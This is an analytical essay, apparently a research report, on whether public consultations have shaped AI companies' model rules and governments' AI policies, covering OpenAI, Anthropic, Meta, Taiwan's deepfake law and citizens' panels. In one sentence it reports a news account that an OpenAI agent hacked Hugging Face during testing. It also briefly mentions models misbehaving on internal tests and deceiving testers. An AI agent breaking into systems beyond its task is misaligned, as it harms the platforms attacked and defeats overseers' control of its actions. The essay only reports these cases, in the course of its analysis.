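OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) is easier to assess. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their views in their own language. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and generated four responses to each. Three covered different opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, one of its models at the time. Each participant ranked the responses to between 5 and 20 prompts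 and gave reasons.

OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because random rankings would agree 50% of the time if OpenAI counted pairs of responses, as seems likely. Each prompt had four responses, which make six pairs, so the participant and the model would have ordered about one pair per prompt differently.

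It's also unclear how much of the agreement is due to the Spec. The ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, and OpenAI thinks this probably influenced its rankings. The model might have favoured responses people like whatever the Spec contained. OpenAI could test this by having the model rank the responses again with the Spec removed or altered. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be poor evidence that people support OpenAI's rules.

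### What OpenAI accepted and refused

OpenAI used two methods to find possible changes where participants and the model disagreed. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they would increase agreement. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher caught things the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, participants would have wanted the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

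OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to accept. *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by LLMBase, a company that sells access to AI models, lists three outcomes.

| What participants supported | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Adopted as a clarification | The old wording was ambiguous |
| More political content tailored to particular people | Refused | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
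| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | More research and product development needed |

OpenAI defines a clarification as a change for cases where participants want something that fits the Spec's existing principles but the wording is ambiguous. OpenAI's principles therefore already supported the change it adopted. The other two proposals went against OpenAI's policy, and the company kept that policy, at least for the time being. These three outcomes don't show that the public changed a principle, although it did improve the wording of a rule.

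The refusal may well have been right, because participants compared single responses and had no reason to think about a campaign that sends a different message to each of ten million voters. OpenAI acknowledges this, but it could have explained the argument to participants and asked whether they still wanted the change. It also didn't show them its final proposals, so nobody knows whether the proposals matched what participants had meant.

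OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the top of the hierarchy consists of hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, including rules against contributing to catastrophes. The bottom consists of defaults such as tone, which a user can change just by asking. The public thus had the most influence over behaviour that users could already adjust themselves, and the least over the rules most relevant to AI safety.

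The exercise belongs at L1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale because OpenAI chose the prompts and could refuse any result. But OpenAI explained its refusals, listed the study's weaknesses and published the data, so other researchers can look for proposals it overlooked.

### Who decides what goes into the Spec now?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) includes a commitment that humanity should control how people use AI and how its behaviour is shaped. In a more modest account of its process, published five months later, OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose a change and that staff from a range of departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one of four regular sources of updates, along with internal problems, policy changes and new products. OpenAI credits many changes to feedback forms, public criticism and its "democratic inputs". It also presents collective alignment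 as a way to help keep humanity in control, but this is a survey whose results staff can reject, which makes it a weak form of control.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, and developers and users direct the model within them. OpenAI invited the public to comment on the values and trade-offs only after choosing them. Infobae does not connect any of the changes it lists to the 2025 survey or any other public process.

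Other pressures may have mattered more. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the update followed growing scrutiny after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The timing does not establish that this scrutiny caused the update, but it shows why a revision that follows a survey is weak evidence that the survey caused the revision.

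In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi found that the new version left the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. OpenAI had also cut back its guidance about loving humanity and being curious, which it treated as matters of style. thezvi objects that loving humanity isn't a style. Members of the public could easily have discussed that question before OpenAI decided it.

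### Who wrote Claude's constitution?

Anthropic's 2023 experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project produced 75 principles from the public and a research model trained on them. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic later used one of those principles to train a model that it released. This is a very small but traceable link between a public vote and a product.

Ovadya and colleagues think the experiment arguably reached L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed its criteria for merging, rewriting and rejecting statements before the vote, and L3 if it had also made a binding commitment to adopt the result. Anthropic could have made both commitments without changing the participants or the voting.

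The experiment's researchers tested the models but didn't ask people outside the process whether they accepted the rules. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* therefore goes too far in saying the experiment showed that rules written by the public can be at least as legitimate as a developer's.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which the company treats as the final authority on how they should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people by name and "several Claude models" among its authors. Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, and says the company expects to consult experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on future versions. It mentions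 no vote, survey or assembly.

Anthropic's own models therefore had a role in writing the document, but Anthropic describes none for the general public. The fifteen reviewers may have improved it a good deal, but consulting people chosen by the company isn't a democratic process. That puts the new constitution at L0 under Ovadya and colleagues' definitions, lower than the 2023 experiment.

The constitution has also changed from a list of separate principles to a long explanation of Anthropic's values and its reasons for them. Anthropic thinks models that understand the reasons will make better judgements in unfamiliar situations. The new format also makes public influence harder to trace. Anyone can check whether a list includes a rule that people voted for, but readers may not notice when a suggestion shapes a paragraph or disappears in a later revision. Anthropic could publish notes linking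 passages to the public comments that influenced them.

In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi points out that the constitution also leaves open who has to approve changes. thezvi suggests that Anthropic promise to consult its lead author, Amanda Askell, and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to say publicly if it overrides either of them. A representative panel of the public could have the same right. Anthropic would still make the final decision, but it would have to disclose when it overruled the panel.

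### Dialogues and surveys

Anthropic has since sought a wider range of views. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes meetings in 2026 with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In a session on neuroscience and character, participants discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests.

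The researchers don't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. A version of the tool that returned an irrelevant message would help separate the two. Either way, this is a good example of the argument from knowledge, because outsiders contributed to a safety idea that staff could test. But it doesn't show shared power, because Anthropic chose whom to invite and says only that it hopes the conversations "might inform" work such as the content of the constitution.

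Two much larger exercises collected opinions. Anthropic interviewed 81,000 Claude users through an AI interviewing tool. Anthropic (2026) also reports a survey of 51,993 Americans that the polling company YouGov carried out in November and December 2025. Unlike the interviews, the survey included people who don't use AI.

Of the Americans surveyed, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. AI companies had the lowest figure of any institution in the survey. These results are hard to reconcile with the polling cited in *Lost in Translation*, in which people preferred that AI companies regulate the technology. The wording or the sample may explain the difference, but the American result suggests that companies can't assume the public accepts their authority.

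Respondents also chose up to three measures that would best ensure AI serves humanity. Forty-seven percent chose legal liability for AI companies, 44% chose putting safety before growth, and 27% chose slowing development for safety. Anthropic describes some of its policy proposals, including mandatory independent testing, as "relevant to these findings", which doesn't mean that the findings led to the proposals.

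Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 people measured opinion precisely, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, but it didn't ask them about a pending decision, so they had no say in one. In a shared decision, the question is still open and someone outside the company has a say in the result. Anthropic could, for example, ask a representative panel when Claude should report a user's crime, and publish beforehand the grounds on which it would overrule the panel.

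### Meta's two kinds of outside body

Meta has given outsiders more power than OpenAI or Anthropic has, though not over AI. Its Oversight Board makes binding decisions on whether individual posts stay online, which Ovadya and colleagues place at L4. The board's broader policy advice isn't binding and counts as L1. They also note that Meta didn't design the board to represent the public.

Meta did intend its Community Forums on AI, the deliberative polls it runs with Stanford, to be representative. But the forums only inform the company's policies and products, so they are also at L1. Meta has given binding power to a different body, which doesn't represent the public.

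It is difficult to trace any particular decision about Meta's AI to a forum. The forums could still have influence, since a product manager who reads that people want to approve an agent's purchases may design the agent differently. Meta could show any such influence by publishing its response to each proposal that participants supported.

### Is it participation-washing?

Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) describe two criticisms of public participation in AI in *Beyond Participatory AI*. Sloane and colleagues condemn "exploitative and extractive forms of community involvement" in machine learning, where organisations take people's knowledge and give little back. Birhane and colleagues warn that participation can make an unfair distribution of power look legitimate, and compare this to colonial rulers who took over local rules and authority structures. They also note that a company can use what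 it learns from participants to increase its profits.

The first charge applies only in part to OpenAI's survey. Rankings of model responses are commercially useful because developers train models on such data. But OpenAI released the data publicly, which makes the survey less extractive.

Whether the second charge, participation-washing, is fair depends largely on what a company claims. OpenAI called its survey an early experiment and admitted that such an automated process might not provide enough legitimacy, which is more candid than participation-washing usually is. Its language about humanity being in control is harder to defend, since the company's staff still decide what the Spec contains.

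Maas and Moreno Inglés also argue that real control would require the power to refuse an AI system altogether, which organisers rarely offer. In the exercises run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, participants could say how a chatbot should talk about politics, but they could not reject the chatbot or stop the company from building another.

One reasonable defence of the companies is that these are early experiments. Ovadya and colleagues think it better to compare companies with their past practice than with an ideal, and warn that attempting too much at once can backfire. That was a good argument in 2023, but it gets weaker each year that companies stay at L1. OpenAI said it would improve every stage of the process, including governance. That commitment would be more convincing if OpenAI also said what result would persuade it to limit its own veto.

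Safety is another defence, since OpenAI's reviewers considered the danger of mass manipulation, which the participants had no way of seeing. The August 2025 survey would also have been a poor basis for binding rules, because people judged isolated examples without weighing one principle against another. But OpenAI designed the survey that way, and a company can't keep using the weakness of its own consultations as a reason to ignore them.

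The last defence is that a company legally liable for the harm its model causes has good reason to want the final say. Tougher liability, which many Americans favour, would strengthen that reason. But a company can give up some decisions without giving up all of them, as Meta does by accepting binding rulings on posts. An L2 process would also let a company keep a veto over proposals that are illegal, seriously dangerous or technically impossible, provided it announced those grounds in advance.

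The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has a different objection. He thinks participation is slow and expensive and may lead to worse decisions. These drawbacks could be justified if AI itself coerced people or had pervasive effects on their lives, but he argues that the institutions and social structures around AI do that instead. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can't opt out of AI once hospitals, banks and courts depend on it. Their reply is more convincing for a bank's lending algorithm than for a chatbot that someone can close.

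Ovadya and colleagues suggest that the case for sharing power is stronger when a decision affects third parties who can't easily avoid the effects, and when those effects are large enough to make sharing power worthwhile. By this standard, the safety tests that a powerful model must pass before release are a better subject for public decision than its tone, because the model could harm people who have never used it.

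Companies have mostly opened their decisions to the public in the opposite order, which is understandable because they give up the least that way. A government could change their incentives. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes making US federal contracts depend on whether a developer uses a constitution chosen by randomly selected citizens.

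## Has public input changed what governments do about AI?

Governments can make rules that every AI company has to follow, so public influence over a government could affect decisions that companies otherwise make on their own. Several governments have asked the public about AI since 2023. It's fairly easy to show that officials received the answers, and sometimes that they agreed with them, but there is very little evidence that the answers changed what officials did.

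### Three governments ask for comments

In *Lost in Translation*, Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno compare consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia. The American consultation was about a safety decision: how to treat powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Colombia asked about a draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI, and Australia asked how to support responsible AI.

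| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| Submissions | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Submissions per million residents | About 1 | About 1.4 | About 19 |
| Largest group of respondents | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (36%) |
| Final document or official response | July 2024 | 12 February 2024 | 17 January 2024 |

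None of the governments advertised widely. The American agency relied on speeches at Washington think tanks and a notice in the government's official journal, then asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia's science ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but left it out of the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Australia did more, holding a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables with 549 participants in total, though it didn't publish who they were. The final report on Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully used algorithms to claim money back from welfare recipients, came out during Australia's consultation and may have prompted more people to respond.

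The three groups of respondents are hard to compare. Colombia's form asked people which sector they worked in, so a professor giving her own opinion would count as an academic there but probably as an individual in the United States. Aaronson and Moreno describe the American respondents as insiders, but 241 of the 326 were individuals. A third of those individuals were anonymous, and one gave only the profession "artist". The anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, so many may have been enthusiasts who had no access to officials but still weren't a cross-section of the country.

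The head of the American agency said it had "listened to concerns" without saying which ones, and the agency's report didn't show how the comments had influenced it. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had incorporated relevant contributions, but the roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and didn't mark any changes.

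Australia's interim response went further, linking public concerns to planned actions and answering particular submissions, including one from the software company Salesforce and one from an anonymous individual. Several submissions had called for specialised oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group to help design guardrails for AI. The group, which ran until September 2024, was the clearest result of public consultation in any of the three countries.

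Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments informed and consulted the public and acknowledged its comments, but that none was responsive. This seems a little harsh on Australia, which by their own account did something small because of the submissions.

Aaronson and Moreno classified the respondents, read the official documents and looked for signs that officials had used the comments. This method can show whether a government left a public record of its reasons. But a comment could have persuaded an official who never wrote that down, and a government that ignored a comment may have been right to do so. A stronger test would list what people asked for and check each request against the draft and the final text. Colombia would be the easiest place to start because it received only 73 responses and both versions of its roadmap are available. Aaronson and Moreno also chose these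 countries partly because they publish the comments they receive, so the sample leaves out more secretive governments, which may do worse.

Even when officials do listen, people may doubt they were heard if there is no record of it. *Lost in Translation* cites an OECD finding that only 32% of people in member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. Trust in industry self-regulation is low too. The polling in which people preferred AI companies to regulate AI also found that only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves.

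### Taiwan's assembly and the fraud law

The most impressive claim of success comes from Taiwan. Audrey Tang, who was minister of digital affairs at the time, says an assembly in March 2024 agreed on three ideas for dealing with deepfake advertisements. More than 85% of members were happy with the package, and the rest found it acceptable. Tang says it became law two months later as a result, and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025.

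The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* describes a deliberative poll held online in one afternoon with software from Stanford. The organisers sent 200,000 text messages from 111, the government's official number, to random phone numbers. They received 1,760 valid responses, a rate of less than 1%, and 447 people attended both sessions in 44 groups of about ten.

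The organisers matched participants to the population on age, gender and region, but not on education, and about 88% had been to college or university. The organisers also wanted roughly half of the participants to use a computer or the internet at work, in line with the national workforce, but 93% of those surveyed did. Twelve of the 44 groups consisted entirely of these digital workers. People with other valuable experience, such as an older market trader who had lost her savings to a fake advertisement, were unlikely to be included.

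Participants rated proposals before and after the discussion.

| Proposal, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should detect and label AI-generated posts | 92.8% | 88.4% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that breach information standards until someone has reviewed them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| The government should impose heavy fines on platforms that misuse AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
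| Platforms should have the main responsibility for reliable information | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should have the main responsibility for reliable information | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Support for tough regulation was already very high when people arrived, so the government would have learned much the same from an ordinary survey. People also seem to have agreed with most of what the organisers put to them. At least 71% must have said both that the platforms should have the main responsibility and that the government should, although the organisers had presented these as alternatives. The one result that officials could not have got from a quick poll was a fall of 27.5 percentage points in support for the disclosure of algorithms. It would be useful to know which arguments changed people's minds.

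These results don't fit Tang's account very well. They show support for separate proposals, with no vote on a package of three, and none of the proposals is about checking who pays for an advertisement. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists the four discussion questions, and none of them mentions fraud or advertising.

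### Was the law already on its way?

The government had been working on the problem for some time before the assembly met.

- In 2023 the Cabinet proposed changes to five laws. The interior minister said these would make platforms verify who was behind online investment advertisements, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *黃仁勳教你存股*.
- By October 2023, platforms had to remove fraudulent investment advertisements within 24 hours of a police notice or pay NT$120,000 for each violation, the Taipei Times (2023) reported.
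- On 21 March 2024, two days before the assembly, officials said that the interior ministry was drafting a special anti-fraud law, which would cover fraud using generative AI and reach the legislature by the end of April. This comes from the Taipei Times (2024).
- On 9 May the Cabinet approved the bill, with fines of NT$2.5 million to NT$25 million for platforms that ignored removal orders, as the Taipei Times (2024) reported.
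- The legislature passed it as part of a package of four laws on 12 and 16 July, according to the Ministry of Justice's *打詐四法三讀，展開打詐新篇章* (2024). The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024) gives 31 July as the date it took effect.

The legislature therefore acted nearly four months after the assembly, not two, and the government had announced the bill before anyone deliberated, so the assembly can't have been the reason for the law. The ministry's own report makes a weaker claim than Tang does, saying only that the event "will also correspond to" the draft.

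The assembly could still have influenced the details. The Cabinet had told the interior ministry to collect suggestions from other ministries, so the digital ministry could have passed on what participants wanted. Fines rose steeply between the 2023 rules and the 2024 bill, and the bill required advertisers to disclose deepfakes of people, a requirement similar to the labelling that participants supported. A copy of the draft dated before 23 March would show whether it already included the higher fines or the disclosure requirement.

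General public pressure may have mattered more than the assembly's one afternoon of discussion. Lo (2024) writes that fraudulent advertisements had spread on platforms for more than ten years with little regulation, and that the new laws passed without much debate. Yu (2024), in *Taiwan Counters FIMI*, dates the government's shift towards fighting fraud to 2022. Politicians in that position had little need for an assembly to show them that a law would be popular.

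The 94% fall, if correct, is evidence about the law, not the assembly. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the law required six platforms, including Google, Facebook and TikTok, to verify advertisers and remove fraudulent advertisements within 24 hours of a notice, which could well reduce scams. But Digital Watch's *Taiwan targets Facebook scam ads with new penalties* reports that the digital ministry planned to penalise Meta for not verifying advertisers on Facebook. It also cites an estimate that Taiwanese victims lose NT$400 million a day to scams of all kinds, with 70% of the losses tied to Facebook. Both accounts may be true, since deepfake investment scams could have collapsed while other kinds continued, but the wider problem wasn't solved.

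A less well-known result of the assembly is more relevant to AI safety. About 88% of participants wanted the government's AI evaluation centre to test whether language models meet standards for reliable information. On 17 April, less than four weeks later, the ministry discussed this with international technology companies, which were positive about submitting their models. The companies also described tools for detecting AI content, but these already existed or were about to launch. The ministry followed up quickly on a specific request, but the discussion did not commit it or the companies to anything.

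### Panels in Britain, Belgium and the European Union

Connected by Data, a British campaign group, organised the People's Panel on AI in November 2023, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Mozilla Foundation was among the funders (Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI*). The panel's 11 members, chosen at random, attended public events held around the summit and followed the summit itself through updates. Their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI, with citizens involved in it (Davies 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*).

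The panel's documented effects are mostly invitations for its members to speak. According to Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2023–24*, a representative of the industry association techUK said it was keen to look at what the recommendations meant for policy. techUK also asked panel members to speak at its digital ethics conference, and another member spoke in Cornwall about AI in education.

A year later, Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2024–25* described "ripples" from its participatory work as a whole, such as a recommendation in a Tony Blair Institute report and a line in a Royal Academy of Engineering submission. Those organisations advise governments, so the panel may have had some indirect influence, but nobody has traced a government decision back to it. In *The Participatory Turn*, Davies and Tennison (2025) say they think the panel proved that public input can keep pace with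 AI policy, but that such efforts "remained firmly on the margin".

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024. The panel had a prominent audience because Belgium was chairing meetings of EU ministers at the time. But EU negotiators had already agreed on the substance of the AI Act, Europe's main law on AI, in December 2023, so the panel's recommendations came too late to affect which uses of AI the law bans or strictly regulates.

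The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience was much larger. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries met three times over three months and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, The Brussels Times reports. AI was one topic among many, alongside social media, media literacy, inequality and preparing for crises. The Commission plans to draw on the recommendations in its efforts to protect democracy, which already include the European Democracy Shield, a programme it presented in November 2025.

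It's too early to say what the Commission will do, and the existing programme will make any influence hard to identify. The Commission could help by publishing a response to each of the 23 recommendations and stating whether the work was already under way.

### Which proposals governments adopt

Researchers know more about participation in local government than about participation in AI policy. The most useful study here is from Spain, where Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith describe a project that followed 611 proposals from 39 participatory processes in 25 municipalities. Because the project tracked each proposal separately, the researchers could compare proposals that the same council accepted and rejected, and could separate the effect of the proposal from the effect of the place. Place matters because a rich town with a sympathetic mayor may adopt proposals that other towns would reject.

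*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) reports that a proposal was more likely to survive if it was cheap, fitted existing policy and had support within the municipality. The features of the proposal mattered most, but the design of the process also mattered. Proposals from participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget, were particularly likely to survive.

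This pattern makes adoption rates a poor measure of influence. If two councils each receive 16 proposals and adopt 12 of them, both have an adoption rate of 75%. But if the first council would have done 11 of the 12 anyway and the second only four, residents changed one decision in the first town and eight in the second. Whether a council adopts proposals it had opposed beforehand is a better guide, even though there will be fewer of them.

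Selective adoption limits what participation can achieve in AI safety, where the most important proposals tend to be expensive or to conflict with existing policy. Delaying a model's release until it passes independent tests, for example, could cost a company a great deal and displease ministers who want investment. If national governments behave like Spanish councils, they will adopt the public's ideas on AI literacy and advisory groups long before its ideas on slowing development. Australia's expert group and the Taiwanese law, which the government already wanted, both fit this pattern. Selective adoption isn't always wrong, since elected officials have to balance a budget and cheap, popular ideas are often good.

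### The United Nations

Citizens have even fewer ways to get a say in how the world manages AI. The UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, is a forum where governments and other groups talk, and it can't make binding rules. It falls well short of the global governing body that the People's Panel asked for.

Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. About 30 organisations support it, including the British research body Ada Lovelace Institute and India's Digital Empowerment Foundation. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. The campaign launched a white paper around the time of the Geneva meeting, and on 31 July it published recommendations for supporting a citizens' track at the next dialogue.

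The campaign was still asking for a track after the first dialogue had ended, so it presumably hadn't been given one. In September it worked on a toolkit to help communities run their own assemblies, with workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington. This could produce useful discussions whether or not the UN listens. However, volunteer-organised assemblies will appear where there are volunteers, and the 118 countries that had joined none of the earlier governance initiatives may get few of them.

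Even a formal citizens' track would have limited power. If an assembly advises a forum whose conclusions are not binding, a government can ignore both the assembly's advice and the forum's conclusions. A track would matter more if its members could question governments and the UN published the answers, because a government that declined to reply would at least have to do so publicly.

### What makes influence more likely

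Public input probably has the most influence when officials make a commitment in advance. In participatory budgeting, they set the money aside before residents decide how to spend it, which may be one reason those proposals did well in Spain. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam draw a similar conclusion from digital projects in the United States and Singapore. They warn that online platforms can attract plenty of engagement but have no real influence unless an institution has committed itself to the process. The institution doesn't have to promise to adopt the public's proposals. Snohomish County's council, for example, was only expected to explain which of its assembly's proposals it accepted or rejected.

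But officials who make such promises may already agree with the public, in which case the promise wouldn't be the reason policy changed. A government that holds hundreds of consultations a year, as Britain does, could test this by choosing half of them at random and requiring a published answer to every major request in those. Researchers could then compare how much the policies changed between draft and final version in the two halves.

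A panel's influence also depends on when it meets. A panel that meets after the main choices are made, like Belgium's, can influence only how officials carry them out. One that meets while a bill is nearly ready, like Taiwan's, will probably see some of its ideas in the law, because many of them are already in the bill. The best time to meet is when officials have to decide but haven't chosen an answer, and organisers should ask officials when that will be before sending invitations.

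An official also has to be responsible for responding to the result. Taiwan's assembly belonged to a ministry whose head attended the Cabinet's announcement of the bill. The People's Panel belonged to a charity-funded campaign, so no minister had to explain what happened to its recommendations. However, a ministry that runs an assembly can choose questions that suit it and then claim public backing for what it had already planned. An independent organiser working to a schedule agreed with the ministry would reduce that risk.

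Participants can keep pressing the government to act on their recommendations if someone pays for it. Members of the People's Panel kept speaking about their recommendations after the panel ended, but they had no right to question a minister. Paris has gone further with a permanent citizens' assembly, whose members work with city officials to turn recommendations into policy. A national panel on AI could meet again after a year, with the same pay as before, and question the responsible minister in public about each recommendation. Members would remember what they had meant, so they would be harder to satisfy with a vague answer than a journalist reading the report for the first time.

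## Which AI safety decisions need experts, and which can the public make?

A minister who had to respond to a citizens' panel could still object that its members know too little about AI to judge the question. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has argued for more than a decade that a group's intelligence depends more on how differently its members think than on how much they know. If she is right, randomly chosen members of the public could make better decisions about AI safety than a committee of AI researchers.

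### Can a varied group beat a group of experts?

Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, argues that good collective decisions depend more on *cognitive diversity*, the differences in people's mental models of the world, than on individual ability. People with different models notice different problems and make different predictions. Nobody knows which problems a country will face over the next twenty years, so nobody can pick the right experts in advance, and including everyone covers the most possibilities. Landemore (2013), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, recommends choosing members by lottery when an assembly is too small to include everyone. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) quotes her strongest version of the claim, that a democratic procedure will probably make better decisions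 than "a council of experts or a benevolent dictator".

Her main support is a theorem and a computer simulation that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, illustrates the theorem with three people looking for the best of four options. Each person can improve on some options but gets stuck on others.

| Current option | Value | Ana moves to | Ben moves to | Chloe moves to |
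|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | stuck | B |
| B | 0.50 | stuck | C | stuck |
| C | 0.75 | D | stuck | stuck |
| D | 1.00 | (best) | (best) | (best) |

Ana does best on her own. Averaged over the four starting points, she ends with a value of 0.75, while Ben and Chloe each end with 0.69. But if Ana starts at A, she gets stuck at B, and a second Ana would get stuck there too. Ben can get them from B to C, and Ana then finishes at D.

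The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that Hong and Page's theorem assumes its own conclusion. Hong and Page assume that the best solver sometimes fails alone, that the whole pool working together never fails, and that extra copies of the best solver add nothing. The "expert" team then consists entirely of copies of one solver. Human experts, unlike copies of an algorithm, can divide up the work, as ten painters would divide up the walls of a house.

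In the simulation, ten randomly chosen solvers beat the ten best out of 6,840. Thompson got the same result, but then built teams with the greatest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure. These did worse than the median of 200 random teams, so diversity can't be the whole explanation for the random teams' success. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn (2017) defends the theorem and calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but finds the point about randomness valuable. Romaniega changed the assumptions to allow members to disagree and proved the opposite theorem, that ability beats diversity. He wants to show that the result depends on the choice of assumptions, and doesn't claim that his version describes society either.

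Benson's *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* raises the most important objection for AI safety. Landemore's argument relies on what Benson calls an "oracle assumption", that the group will recognise a better answer as soon as someone suggests it. Ana, Ben and Chloe can all see that C is better than B. But if a nurse and an engineer disagree about whether a new filter makes a medical chatbot safer, nobody else in the group may be able to tell who is right, and the answer may not be clear for years.

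Benson still supports deliberation, using a model in which each extra person who thinks the same way adds less. In that model, adding a nurse to a panel of ten engineers would help more than adding an eleventh engineer. This is a reasonable argument for mixed panels, but not for replacing the engineers.

Research on groups also suggests that the need for experts depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier findings that diversity matters more when people estimate a quantity, while ability matters more on hard technical or mathematical problems. *The more the merrier?* adds that large groups may do worse on complex problems where it's hard to show that an answer is right. Finding out why a model deceives its testers is one such problem. Predicting how often patients will ignore a chatbot's warning is closer to estimation,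 and a varied group might do it well.

### What copying does to a majority

Another argument for involving large numbers of people is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. It applies when a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and voters judge independently. Adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be right if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and less likely if each is more likely to be wrong.

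With 101 voters who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right when at least 51 of them are. The chance of this is the sum, over every *k* from 51 to 101, of C(101, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(101 − *k*), where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of 101.

| 101 voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Each is right 60% of the time, independently | 98% |
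| Each is right 45% of the time, independently | 16% |
| Each is right 60% of the time, but 21 copy one source | 71% |
| All copy one source that is right 60% of the time | 60% |

Copying by 21 people has a large effect. When their source is wrong, which happens 40% of the time, the other 80 voters must supply all 51 correct votes needed for a majority, and they do so only about 28% of the time.

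An echo chamber removes most of the benefit of consulting many people. If its members take their opinions from one trusted leader and dismiss everyone else, a thousand of them are no more reliable than the leader. Likewise, if fifty AI researchers all base their estimates of the risk of catastrophe on the same influential essay, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the essay itself.

A citizens' assembly faces a version of the same problem, because all its members hear the same witnesses. A briefing is still worthwhile if it makes members accurate enough. If each member was right 45% of the time before the briefing, and all of them afterwards copied a witness who was right 60% of the time, the chance that their majority was right would rise from 16% to 60%. They would do much better still if they learned enough to judge the evidence for themselves.

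Condorcet's theorem, which shows when a majority is likely to be correct, doesn't apply to questions that have no right answer, such as whether a new medicine is worth a small chance of disaster. A majority vote might still be a fair way to decide those questions.

### The case for leaving it to experts

People without technical training can make serious mistakes about a technical subject. For example, a panel might ban a model from discussing how viruses spread, then discover that the ban made the model useless to hospitals trying to stop an outbreak. Supporters of expert control also worry about speed, secrecy and manipulation.

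*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers some of these worries by separating four tasks. It argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident, which specialists need to do quickly. In an emergency, officials should choose the response within limits an assembly set beforehand.

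This is a good answer if the emergency resembles one the assembly imagined. Otherwise, officials will have to interpret the limits themselves, so the later review needs enough power to make them careful.

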